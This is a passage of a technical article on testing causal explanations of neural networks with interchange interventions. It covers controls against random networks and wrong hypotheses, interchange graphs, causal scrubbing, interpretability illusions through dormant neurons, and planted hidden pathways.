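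p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the usual 5% threshold. In a swap experiment with DAS, the experimenter has to fit a new alignment to each randomised network, using the same pairs and amount of training.

The paper's demonstrations use probes rather than swaps, but they show why chance is the wrong comparison. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive far better than chance, but no better, to a significant degree, than they did on 100 randomised versions of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly beat the randomised versions. Much of that information is already present in the vectors for individual words, and it survives a pass through random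 layers.

The comparison must also account for the search for a site. If an experimenter tries 24 layers and each has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 71%. The experimenter can take the best layer in every randomised network too, or choose the layer on one set of pairs and report the score on a different set.

Beating random networks is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. It shows that training made a difference, not that the hypothesis names the right variable. The third control is therefore to fit alignments for deliberately wrong hypotheses with the same method. Sutter and colleagues did this with two algorithms for the formula

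(P and Q) or (Q and R),

where P, Q and R each record whether two items are equal. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then combines them with "or". The other computes Q and "P or R", then combines them with "and". Both give the same output for every input.

The researchers trained networks to use one algorithm and store its variables at the second layer, then tested both algorithms at that layer. They balanced the pairs so that the predicted output changed in half of them, so an intervention that never changed the output would score 50%.

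| Algorithm that the network was trained to use | Right algorithm, linear map | Wrong algorithm, linear map | Wrong algorithm, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| Q, "P or R" | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

With linear maps, a score of 75% would not be evidence for either algorithm, although it is well above the baseline. Even a score of 100% would not be evidence if the maps were non-linear. An experimenter could not know this without testing the wrong hypothesis for comparison.

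The wrong hypotheses should include the closest rivals on the list and at least one nonsense variable. For example, the experimenter can assign each name a random bit and invent an algorithm whose output depends on that bit. If the search fits this variable on the training pairs, it has enough freedom to memorise names. The score should fall to the baseline on held-out names, because the bits are unrelated to anything the network computes.

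### Familiar inputs and unfamiliar ones

Held-out values usually still come from the kind of data the network was trained on, which can be too narrow. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, which studied 270 small transformer networks that classify strings of brackets. The training data was designed to contain an accidental match. Every string labelled true had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like "(())()", while every string labelled false had neither property. A network could therefore reach perfect accuracy by either counting brackets or checking the nesting.

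The networks differed in depth, number of attention heads, strength of regularisation and random seed, but all reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings such as "))((())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. Some networks mostly followed the counting rule, and others the nesting rule. A small group classified the strings by their first bracket alone. These networks had not followed that rule on familiar data, where it fails on half of the strings labelled false.

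To find out what the networks relied on, Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. This is an ablation, which removes information, not an interchange intervention. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the unfamiliar strings changed substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated across the networks (0.24).

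The correlation is low partly because the effects on familiar strings were small and so varied little. The small effects also made the familiar strings uninformative, since an experimenter who used only those would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter. The researchers suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others.

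Some components changed their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. On familiar ones, one type of attention head marked either the positions that violate the nesting rule or the positions that don't, depending on how the string ended. A quarter of these heads consistently marked violations on the unfamiliar strings. A site may therefore hold one variable on familiar inputs and another on unfamiliar ones, so an experimenter making a claim about both kinds of input has to test and score both.

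### A reporting checklist

Readers need information about the tested pairs to judge an IIA. The table lists what to report and gives the expected figures for the running example when the experimenter draws 100 random inputs and tests all 9,900 pairs.

The worst stratum's score should be reported with its sample size and interval, because the lowest of many scores will be low by chance. Suppose there are 20 strata of 20 independent pairs, and noise gives each pair a 5% chance of failing. Even if the hypothesis is right, the chance that at least one stratum scores 85% or less is 79%. Testing a new sample from the worst stratum shows whether its low score was due to chance.

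| What to report | Running example: site holds C, hypothesis says Y |
|---|---|
| Distinct bases and sources, as well as pairs | 100 inputs, each used as both; 9,900 pairs |
| Inputs removed by filtering, by stratum | None |
| Separation rate for each rival | C 19%, "A and B" 38%, A 44%, B 44%, no effect 47% |
| Do-nothing baseline | 53% |
| Overall IIA, with an interval from resampling inputs | 81%, interval about 75% to 87% |
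| IIA by stratum | C true in the source: 100%; C false and "A and B" the same in both inputs: 100%; C false and "A and B" different: 0% |
| Worst stratum, with its share of the pairs | 0%, on 19% of the pairs |
| If an optimiser chose the site: scores on held-out values, untrained networks and wrong hypotheses | Not needed, because the experimenter chose the site by hand |

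## Finding failures by mapping where swaps succeed

A separation table covers only the rival hypotheses the experimenter has listed. If a hypothesis scores 78% and no listed rival does better, the right variable may be missing from the list, and the failed swaps are the best clue to what it is. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li et al., 2026), the source of the running example, sorts inputs into groups within which swaps succeed, then looks for the property that distinguishes the groups.

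### From single swaps to groups of inputs

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, with the risk described earlier that this filter hides a shortcut.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS, and measure its IIA. A score near 100% may need no further diagnosis, and a score near chance suggests that the site is wrong. The method is meant for scores in between.
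3. Swap activations between every two inputs in both directions. Draw an edge between two inputs if both swaps match the hypothesis, then extract groups in which nearly every two inputs share an edge.
4. Train a classifier to predict an input's group from its features, and test it on new inputs.

The third step produces an interchange graph, whose points are inputs and whose edges are successful two-way swaps. If every pair of inputs in a group shares an edge, the group is a clique, and the hypothesis holds on it without exception. But finding the largest clique in a big graph is generally impractical, and a single noisy swap can keep a group from being a clique. Li and colleagues therefore accept any group in which at least 98% of the pairs share an edge, which is a density of at least 0.98.

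The search starts separately from each of the ten inputs with the most edges. It repeatedly adds the input that keeps the density highest, and stops when any addition would bring the density below 0.98. The largest of the ten resulting groups becomes the first group. The search then removes this group from the graph and repeats the process on the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end form the last group.

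A graph's density is usually lower than the IIA on the same pairs, because a swap that succeeds in only one direction counts as half a success for IIA but adds no edge. If the density is d, the IIA can be anywhere from d to (1 + d)/2.

Swaps take up most of the computation, and their number grows with the square of the number of inputs. A graph of 512 inputs requires 261,632 swaps for one variable at one site. The classifier avoids some of these swaps because it can assign a new input to a group without running any.

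### Recovering the missing variable

In the logic experiment, each input has six tokens. A is true if the third and fifth tokens differ, B if the first and sixth differ, and C if the second and fourth are the same. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to output Y = (A and B) or C, using a generated dataset of 20,000 examples (an appendix lists 2,048 training examples). The model reached 99.7% accuracy on test inputs.

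They deliberately started with an incomplete hypothesis whose only variable was Y. DAS found a nearly perfect site for Y at the final position, as expected, but also an earlier site with an IIA of about 0.78. They mapped the swaps at this earlier site and got two groups, one where "A and B" was false and one where it was true. Agreement was high within each group and low between them.

The idealised network, in which the site holds C and the hypothesis says Y, gives the same pattern:

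| "A and B" in base and source | Ordered pairs | Score of the Y hypothesis | Do-nothing baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| False in both | 36 | 100% | 50% |
| True in both | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Different | 24 | 50% | 50% |
| All pairs | 64 | 81.25% | 53% |

The measured 0.78 is close to the idealised 81.25%. In the idealised network, every failure comes from the third row, because the swap transfers C but leaves "A and B" at its base value. A property that is constant within each group but differs between groups is therefore a good candidate for something Y depends on that the site doesn't hold. In this case, the experimenter should replace Y with two variables, "A and B" and C.

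The perfect score in the second row of the table is uninformative because Y is always true when "A and B" is true. The hypothesis never predicts a change there, so a site with no effect would also score 100%. The evidence for splitting Y comes from the first group, where the baseline is only 50%, and from the failures across groups.

Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure with "A and B" as the hypothesised variable. They found a nearly perfect site for it and an earlier site that scored above the baseline. Mapping the earlier site again gave two groups, and A was always false in one of them. They concluded that "A and B" has A and B as separate components, which completes the formula.

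This second round is less convincing than the first. If A is false, "A and B" is false whatever B is, so the hypothesis predicts no change for any pair in that group. A separate alignment search provides stronger support because it located A itself at the same position and layer.

The formula (A or C) and (B or C) gives the same output as Y for every input, so we can't tell from the model's answers which of the two it computes. Li and colleagues conclude from the recovered variables that the model computes (A and B) or C. Fitting alignments for "A or C" and "B or C" would test that conclusion more directly.

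For the fourth step, they trained two classifiers, one on the truth values of A, B and C and the other on features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features out of a large set. Both could predict which group an unseen input belonged to, and their predictions mostly agreed. The first classifier depends on someone having already thought of A, B and C, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can assemble a formula from known parts than that it can discover the parts.

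### Position in a list and the language of a city

The second experiment again examines how language models connect words that belong together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had shown that position explains the model's answers well at the ends of a list but poorly in the middle. Li and colleagues tested whether they could find this pattern from the graph, without plotting the results by position. They gave a small Gemma model lists of ten sentences of the form "John fills a cup with beer", each list followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The model answered more than 98% of the questions correctly.

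They swapped the whole activation vector at the end of the question, in layer 15, for every pair among 512 inputs. The graph's density was only 24%. One group was mostly questions about the first three sentences or the last one, and the rest were mostly about the fourth to ninth, which matches the earlier finding. If the four positions in the first group are equally common, a swap that does nothing would match the hypothesis on only about a quarter of the pairs, so high agreement in this group is informative.

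Two classifiers then selected unseen inputs for the well-explained group:

| What the classifier uses | IIA in the selected group | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the sentence in question | 90% | 81% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

The better result for the autoencoder features suggests that position in the list doesn't fully determine whether a swap will work. But a classifier can also raise its score by selecting fewer inputs, so the comparison needs the share of inputs that each classifier selects. The advantage of the position rule is that a reader can understand it and use it to choose new inputs.

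Neither classifier identifies what the model uses in the middle of the list. Researchers came up with the lexical and reflexive mechanisms as rival explanations and built pairs to separate them. The graph can show where to look for another mechanism, but researchers still have to work out what it might be.

The third experiment used city names from RAVEL and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A version of DAS searched for a subspace that holds a city's language but not its country, continent or other attributes. The subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out pairs, and the graph's density was about 10%. The graph contained one dense group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98% agreement. The remaining cities formed a group with very low agreement. A classifier using autoencoder features reproduced this division with 90%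 accuracy.

Li and colleagues interpret this as a subspace that separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. But a site with no effect would produce much the same graph. Swaps between two English-speaking cities would all succeed, because the hypothesis predicts no change, and swaps between languages would all fail. Each language would form its own group, with the largest groups for the most common languages. The classifier can't rule this out, because the model's activations can differ between English-speaking cities and others even if the chosen subspace has no effect. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would need cross-language swaps that change the answer as predicted.

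Li and colleagues note that the method requires someone to specify a task and a candidate hypothesis first, so it can't interpret a network automatically. They also note that they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable, and that with several interacting variables, small errors may accumulate until no large group has high agreement.

### The search for consistent inputs in 2020

Researchers have looked for groups like these since the first interchange interventions on BERT. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* used 2,678 sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "plants" and "flowers". The hypothesised algorithm determines whether the first word entails the second, and reverses the result if the sentences contain "not". The researchers considered 36 places where BERT might store the relation between the words. Mapping all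 36 would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so they tested a random sample at each place, chose the most promising place, and ran about 7 million swaps there.

The groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples mentioned earlier are non-overlapping cliques in the resulting graph and together contain 9% of the dataset. The largest has only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms (more specific words, like "flowers"), which the researchers took as a sign that it covers a coherent area of meaning and isn't a random sample.

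Size alone would have been a poor criterion for choosing groups. Each relation holds in exactly half of the examples, so a site with no effect would produce two cliques of 1,339 examples each. The researchers therefore required each group to contain swaps that change the output. In the running example, the four inputs with C true similarly form a clique, but Y is true for all of them, so no swap among them should change the output.

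In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the same approach to more complex sentences, using 1,000 examples, which gave a million ordered pairs per site. They found much larger groups in BERT, which had learned the task, than in an older type of network that had not. They required at least one swap in each group to change the output, which is a weak condition because a group of 100 inputs has 9,900 ordered pairs of different inputs.

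The 2020 paper also compared its groups with chance. If each of n inputs shares an edge with each other input with probability ½, the expected number of cliques of size k is

C(n, k) · 2^(−k(k−1)/2).

For 2,678 inputs and any k above 20, this is less than 10⁻⁸, so independent coin tosses are very unlikely to produce a group of 98. A hypothesis that names the wrong variable could still produce one, because its failures are not independent coin tosses. In the running example, the wrong hypothesis holds without exception on three quarters of all inputs.

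### Combining algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues argue that requiring every swap to succeed was too rigid, because one failure is enough to exclude an input from a group. They also propose explaining the excluded inputs with a different algorithm. For example, the three-number adder might start by adding the first two numbers on some inputs and the last two on others. A combined algorithm specifies which procedure applies to which inputs.

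To build one, they draw a separate graph for each candidate algorithm. An edge has weight 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, ½ if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it succeeds in neither, so the average weight equals the IIA. The experimenter chooses a minimum IIA, such as 95%, and then proceeds as follows:

1. For each algorithm, sort the unassigned inputs by their number of edges, and add them to a group as long as its IIA stays above the minimum.
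2. Assign the largest group to its algorithm, and remove those inputs from all the graphs.
3. Repeat until no algorithm can take any more inputs.
4. Assign the remaining inputs to the trivial hypothesis that the site holds the finished answer.

Pîslar and colleagues call the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a combination of algorithms its faithfulness. The combination's strength, or coverage, is the share of inputs assigned to an algorithm other than the trivial one. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm would give perfect faithfulness and zero coverage. Requiring higher faithfulness generally lowers coverage.

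The wrong hypothesis in the running example shows the trade-off. It reaches 100% agreement on six of the eight inputs, 93% on seven, and 79% on all eight. The last figure is lower than the earlier 81.25% because these graphs leave out pairs of an input with itself.

The researchers analysed layer 7 of a GPT-2 small model that adds three numbers. When they set the minimum IIA between 90% and 100%, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than any single algorithm. They take this as evidence that the model moves from one stage of the addition to the next at different layers for different inputs.

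The second task has 64 inputs, each a logical expression with two truth values, an "and" or "or", and up to three negations. With a minimum of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs at layer 10, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. With a minimum of 80%, every single algorithm and every combination covered all the inputs, so coverage could not distinguish the hypotheses.

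High coverage can also come from wrong algorithms. If a site holds A in the running example, the hypothesis that it holds "A and B" is perfectly faithful on all four inputs with B true, because A and "A and B" have the same value there. Adding candidate algorithms gives the search more such coincidences to use. In the logic task, the search also chose the groups and measured their coverage on the same 64 inputs. The alignments had been trained on 4,096 pairs, the total number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs can form. The 75% and 88% therefore describe coverage on those inputs and do not predict coverage on new ones.

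### When a well-explained group is evidence

An experimenter could use any of these methods to make a poor hypothesis look good. Li and colleagues' search returns only groups with a density of at least 0.98, so 98% agreement inside such a group mostly reflects the threshold. Even a bad hypothesis usually has a group like this, since two inputs joined by an edge already have a density of 1.

A group of inputs can count as evidence if the experimenter can describe it without referring to the swap results, and if the description works on fresh inputs. To test this, the experimenter writes down a rule, such as "'A and B' is false", draws new inputs that satisfy it, and runs swaps among them. If the original inputs matched only by chance, agreement will fall. The report should also give the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule, the do-nothing baseline inside the group, and the scores for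 swaps among inputs outside the group and for swaps between inside and outside inputs.

Passing this test supports only a limited claim. In the running example, the rule covers 75% of the inputs, and the Y hypothesis passes on any number of fresh inputs that the rule covers, even though Y matches C on them only by accident.

The experimenter can avoid this problem by using the group to revise the hypothesis, then testing the revision on all inputs. Here, the division suggests splitting Y into "A and B" and C. The hypothesis that the site holds C then scores 100% on all 64 pairs, including the 12 on which Y failed. If a revised hypothesis works only inside the old group, the experimenter has restricted the claim without explaining the failures.

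### Searching for pairs that fail

An interchange graph contains only sampled inputs, so it can miss rare failures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns more generally that an average faithfulness score can hide failures on individual inputs. The alternative to relying on a sample is to search for failures deliberately.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) did this for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that supposedly perform a task on their own. For three circuits from the literature, it searched for the inputs on which the circuit's output differs most from the full model's. It also derived the number of inputs needed to bound such errors with high probability. As a rough guide, if 1% of inputs are bad, the earlier formula (1 − p)^n gives a chance just under 5% that 299 independent inputs include no bad one. So 299 successes in a row support a failure rate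 under 1%, but they don't identify the inputs that might still fail.

Two other methods replace sampling with stricter requirements. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks mathematically that a circuit stays faithful over a continuous range of replaced activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a network's parameters into components and requires every subset that includes the important ones to reproduce the output. Both guard against failures that a sample would miss, but neither chooses base–source pairs to separate two named variables.

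Work on causal models in general comes closer to that. In *EvoSCM* (2026), a language model receives several competing causal models and designs the intervention on which their predictions differ most. It then compares the predictions with the result, describes any systematic error as a short rule, and revises the models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) looks for the intervention that needs the fewest resources among those on which two models disagree. For interchange interventions, the equivalent would be to use the separation table repeatedly, choosing each new pair to separate the remaining hypotheses.

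When no surviving hypothesis explains a failure, the experimenter can vary the failed pair one feature at a time. In the running example, the Y hypothesis predicts true for the base (false, false, false) and the source (true, true, false), but the network outputs false. The failure disappears when any one feature of the source is changed, but remains when any one feature of the base is changed. These six swaps show that the failure depends on the source having A and B true and C false.

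These single changes miss the role of the base. Changing A and B together in the base also removes the failure, because "A and B" is then true in both inputs. Testing all 15 ways of changing two features at once would reveal this, bringing the total to 21 swaps. The experimenter should again repeat each swap with several concrete inputs, since a search for failures will also pick up accidental ones. The resulting pairs belong in a separate set from the random pairs, because a set selected for its failures can't be used to estimate how often the hypothesis fails.

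## What a wider set cannot settle

A search for failing pairs can only cover inputs that the experimenter is willing to use. If two variables agree on all of those inputs, no pair can distinguish them. Unusual inputs or unusual combinations of activations can, but they may make the network behave in ways it never does in normal operation, so both failures and successes become harder to interpret.

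### Two inputs that are always equal

The LessWrong forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a very small example. A model has two inputs, X1 and X2, which are always equal because the only admissible input pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). X3 copies X1, the output X5 copies X3, and X4 has no effect on the output. Anyone who looks at the model can see that X1 causes the output and X2 is irrelevant.

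The proposed explanation is a chain of three variables, Y1, Y2 and Y3, each copying the one before. The post correctly matches Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5, but deliberately matches Y1 to the irrelevant input X2. The causal test sets Y2 in the explanation and X3 in the model to the same value, and checks that the results agree.

| Input (X1, X2) | Value forced on X3 | X2, X3, X5 in the model | Y1, Y2, Y3 in the explanation |
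|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), not admissible | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The explanation passes on both admissible inputs, although the cause it gives is wrong. Only an inadmissible input exposes the mistake, so testing every allowed combination of values doesn't reveal it.

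One could defend the explanation on the grounds that it is equivalent to the model on the two inputs in question. The post's author replies that interpretability should reveal how an algorithm works, so that people can predict its behavior on new inputs. Someone who believed this explanation would predict the wrong output for (1, 0).

The puzzle doesn't affect every pair of variables that always agree. X3 and X4 also have the same value on both admissible inputs, but with (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying X3 changes the output to 1, while copying X4 leaves it at 0. So an interchange intervention can show which of two perfectly correlated sites the network uses, but not which of two perfectly correlated input features gave the site its value.

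### Three ways to respond

One commenter observed that whether an explanation is valid always depends on the set of inputs, and gave a general method for constructing counterexamples. The commenter numbered the admissible inputs from 1 to n and described a second model that behaves identically to the original on those inputs but adds 1 to its results on inputs above n. Any explanation that passes for the original also passes for the second model, but fails for the second model on input n + 1. The post's author agreed, said this was unsurprising, and suggested that researchers work out which assumptions would rule such cases out.

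Another commenter wanted to allow explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, because models often learn rules that work on typical inputs and fail on specially constructed ones. Such an explanation should state its condition, which here is X1 = X2. The author agreed that the condition makes the predictions correct, but not that it makes the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

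An experimenter in this position has three options, and the simplest is to widen the domain. A single run on (1, 0) shows that the output follows X1. But that input may never have been in the training data, and the network may treat it differently from other inputs. Some of the bracket-classifying networks described earlier followed a rule on unfamiliar strings that they had not followed on familiar ones.

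Another option is to intervene on the activations directly, for example by replacing the part of the first layer that encodes X1 and leaving the part that encodes X2. If the two parts are separate, the later layers receive exactly what the input (1, 0) would give them. This is useful when nobody can construct a suitable input, but it still takes the network outside the domain.

The last option is to keep the domain and weaken the claim. The tests in the table support the weaker claim that, when X1 and X2 are equal, X3 holds their common value and the output depends on it. They don't show which input the value comes from.

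### States that no input produces

A swap can combine activations that never occur together, even if the base and the source are both ordinary inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that a site holds the carry bit in two-digit addition. The base is 14 + 25 = 39, which has no carry, and the source is 17 + 28 = 45, which has a carry. The hypothesis predicts that the model will output 49 after the swap.

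To output 49, the network has to process a units digit of 9 together with a carry. Two digits never produce that combination, because their largest possible sum is 9 + 9 = 18. If the network outputs something else, its later layers may have no rule for a case they never had to handle. With random digits, 4.5% of base-source pairs create this combination, and the experimenter can score them separately. If all the failures are among these pairs, the evidence still supports the claim that the network uses the carry bit for every combination of carry and units digit that two digits can produce, but not the stronger claim that the carry bit works independently of the units digit.

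The problem affects more swaps if the network also keeps the original digits and uses them later. Every swap that changes the carry then leaves the network with a carry that doesn't match the base digits.

In other tasks, an ordinary input produces the same combination of values as the swap, so the experimenter can compare the activations in the two cases. In the running example, where the output is (A and B) or C, suppose the hypothesis is that the site holds C. Swapping C from (true, true, true) into (false, false, false) should then put the network in the state it reaches on (false, false, true). If the activations after the swap look very different from those on that third input, the swap has moved something besides C or has moved C incompletely.

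### The exchange about causal scrubbing

Some researchers avoid part of this difficulty by making only swaps that should not matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method in which the experimenter replaces activations throughout a network with activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies the swap is harmless. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

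These are should-stay tests, so a hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters always passes, because it permits no replacements. The method also cannot distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the dataset. Redwood Research adds that if two features are only highly correlated, mistaking a detector of one for a detector of the other will hardly lower the score.

The method also needs a second input with the right property. Suppose a hypothesis allows swaps only between texts with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. There is probably only one such text on the web, so the dataset has no second text to swap in. An experimenter who can write new texts with the property can solve this problem, but a larger random sample is unlikely to help.

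A commenter asked whether one could also make swaps that should break the behaviour and check that they do. An interchange intervention on a should-change pair works much like this. The reply was that such swaps might be a good idea, but could take the model so far from its usual distribution of activations that the test fails even though the hypothesis correctly describes normal operation.

The predicted result of a swap assumes that the site holds the variable and that the later layers can handle the new combination the swap creates. If the swap fails, at least one of these assumptions is false. To conclude that the site does not hold the variable, the experimenter needs some evidence that the later layers can handle the combination, such as natural inputs with the same combination on which the network gives the right output.

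Swaps that are harmless individually can also combine to put a network in an unusual state. Redwood Research tested a three-part hypothesis about a small network that checks whether brackets balance. The most detailed version of the test combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The network kept 72% of its performance, on a scale where 100% is its normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. The team concluded that the hypothesis was subtly wrong. But part of the drop could also come from mixing so many inputs, and the score alone isn't enough to determine how much. One of the researchers later wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret such numbers.

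### A successful swap through a dormant neuron

The opposite problem is a swap that gives the predicted output through a route the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, illustrates it with a network that has three hidden neurons and outputs the same number x that it receives. Neurons h1 and h3 both copy x, and h2 is always zero. The output is 2·h2 + h3, so h1 has no influence on it.

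Copying h3 from the source transfers x, as expected. Copying the direction that gives h1 and h2 equal weight also transfers x, without changing h3 directly.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after copying h3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after copying the direction of h1 and h2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the swap has to raise the sum of h1 and h2 from 1 to 5. It divides the increase of 4 equally between the two neurons, so h2 becomes 2 and raises the output by 4. The sum gets its information about x from h1, which has no effect on the output, but the swap changes the output through h2, which normally carries no information.

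This works for every base and source, so the hypothesis that the direction holds x scores 100% on any intervention set, however large and varied. The site is a single linear direction, so the perfect score doesn't depend on the kind of flexible map that can match almost any algorithm to any network.

Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks:

- Remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output, and repeat the swap. If the effect is about as strong as before, that is evidence against an illusion. In the example, only h2 remains, and copying zero onto zero does nothing.
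- Compare how much the activations vary along the two parts on ordinary inputs. Here h1 varies with x, while h2 doesn't vary at all.

The first check can also raise suspicion about a correct site, as it does in the earlier two-neuron network for "p and q". The network's output depends only on the sum of the neurons, and rotating the coordinates by 20 degrees gives a direction that holds p. Part of this direction changes the difference between the neurons but not their sum, so it can't affect the output. Without that part, the swap copies the source's whole sum, which mixes p with q. For the base (false, true) and the source (true, false), the network then outputs false, whereas swapping the full direction gives true, as the p hypothesis predicts. The second check clears the site because the sum varies on ordinary inputs, taking the values 0, 0.60, 1.28 and 1.88. It's therefore worth running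 both checks.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues rejected Makelov and colleagues' interpretation of their results. According to Liu and Chen's *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Wu and colleagues also disputed how common such cases are in practice. The three-neuron network proves that the illusion is possible, but it doesn't show how often a search for a site in a trained network finds an illusory one.

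### Hidden pathways in language models

Later work by Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, puts the dispute in more general terms. They find that common interventions often push activations away from those the network normally produces. They call the shift harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. They also modify a training penalty that keeps activations closer to normal after a swap.

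The two kinds of shift are hard to tell apart in a real network because nobody knows which successful swaps used the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, they add a unit that responds to a particular direction in a later layer, and set its threshold slightly above the highest value that any prompt in their benchmark produces. The unit is inactive on all of these prompts, so the model's answers don't change, but a swap can push the activations past the threshold. Running each swap again with the pathways switched off shows whether its success depended on them.

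Measuring how far the swapped activations at the site were from normal ones did not identify the wrong successes. Liu and Chen score a detector from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it ranks every wrong success above every genuine one and 0.5 is chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. If anything, the activations were closer to normal in successes through a planted pathway than in genuine successes. An experimenter therefore can't rule out a hidden pathway by showing that the activations at the site look ordinary.

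A test on the later layers worked better. It limits each later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Liu and Chen describe this case as unsolved.

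Searches for a site were especially likely to use the hidden pathways. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the "he" or "she" task in models with the more visible kinds of pathway. In 81% to 100% of its successes, the pathways supplied most of the preference for the predicted answer. DAS is trained only to produce the right output, so nothing in the training favors the normal route.

These figures don't show how common the problem is in unmodified models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successes relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In an unmodified Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the share was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement, but that test was designed to bring out the problem by barring DAS from the directions the model was thought to use. Because the check can miss unusual combinations of normal values, a low share doesn't prove that the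 normal mechanism produced the successes.

A successful swap shows that the later layers can turn a change at this site into the predicted output. To claim that they do so in normal operation, the experimenter also needs evidence that the same downstream activity occurs without a swap.

### When part of a state does more than the whole

Another warning sign is when copying a learned direction changes the output more than copying the entire activation vector does. The extra effect can't simply be information from the source run. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains where it comes from.

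Let Δ be the difference between the source's and the base's activations at the site, and let w be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each activation. For small changes, copying a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ).

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to a change along d, and the second is the difference between source and base along d. If the experimenter splits the vector into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of copying the whole vector. Copying one direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole vector only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

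The formula is exact in the three-neuron network. For base 1 and source 5, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1).

| What the swap copies | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| The direction with h1 and h2 in equal amounts | +4 |
| The direction with h1 and h2 in opposite amounts | −4 |
| h3 | +4 |
| Everything | +4 |

The direction in the first row has an effect only because the swap leaves out the second row, which cancels it in a normal run. Its effect is no larger than that of copying everything, so comparing the two would not have flagged it. A different direction, a mixture of all three neurons, raises the output by 8.3, from 1 to 9.3, although the source's output is only 5. A method that rewards larger effects will move towards that direction.

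Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same in language models. In one of their tasks, a small Qwen model judges film reviews, and they measure how far its preference between "great" and "terrible" shifts. Copying the whole state just before the output shifts the preference exactly as much as changing the review does, because that state carries everything about the input that reaches the output. Intervening along a direction found by DAS shifted the preference three times as far. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the effect of changing the input instead of rewarding ever larger shifts.

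Inside the networks, DAS also produced effects at sites where copying the whole state had no significant effect, so the strength of a learned effect is poor evidence that the site is the right one. Copying the whole state shows how much of the change the site passes on in the network itself, without an optimiser. IIA can hide a learned effect that exceeds this amount, because it measures only whether the predicted answer wins, not by how much.

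### Six errors, two of which IIA detected

The limits so far concern the site the experimenter swaps. Méloux and colleagues present six controlled cases, each pairing a correct explanation with an incorrect one, and in some of them the error lies outside that site. IIA distinguished the two explanations only in the fourth and fifth cases.

| Case | What the incorrect explanation gets wrong | Detected by IIA |
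|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores a resource that affects the final number of prey animals | no |
| 2 | Ignores a backup path to the output | no |
| 3 | Gives the intermediate variable the wrong values, then compensates | no |
| 4 | Claims that an intermediate variable affects the output, when it doesn't | yes |
| 5 | Describes wrongly what happens at a value that never occurs | yes |
| 6 | Claims that an intermediate variable has no effect on the output, when it does | no |

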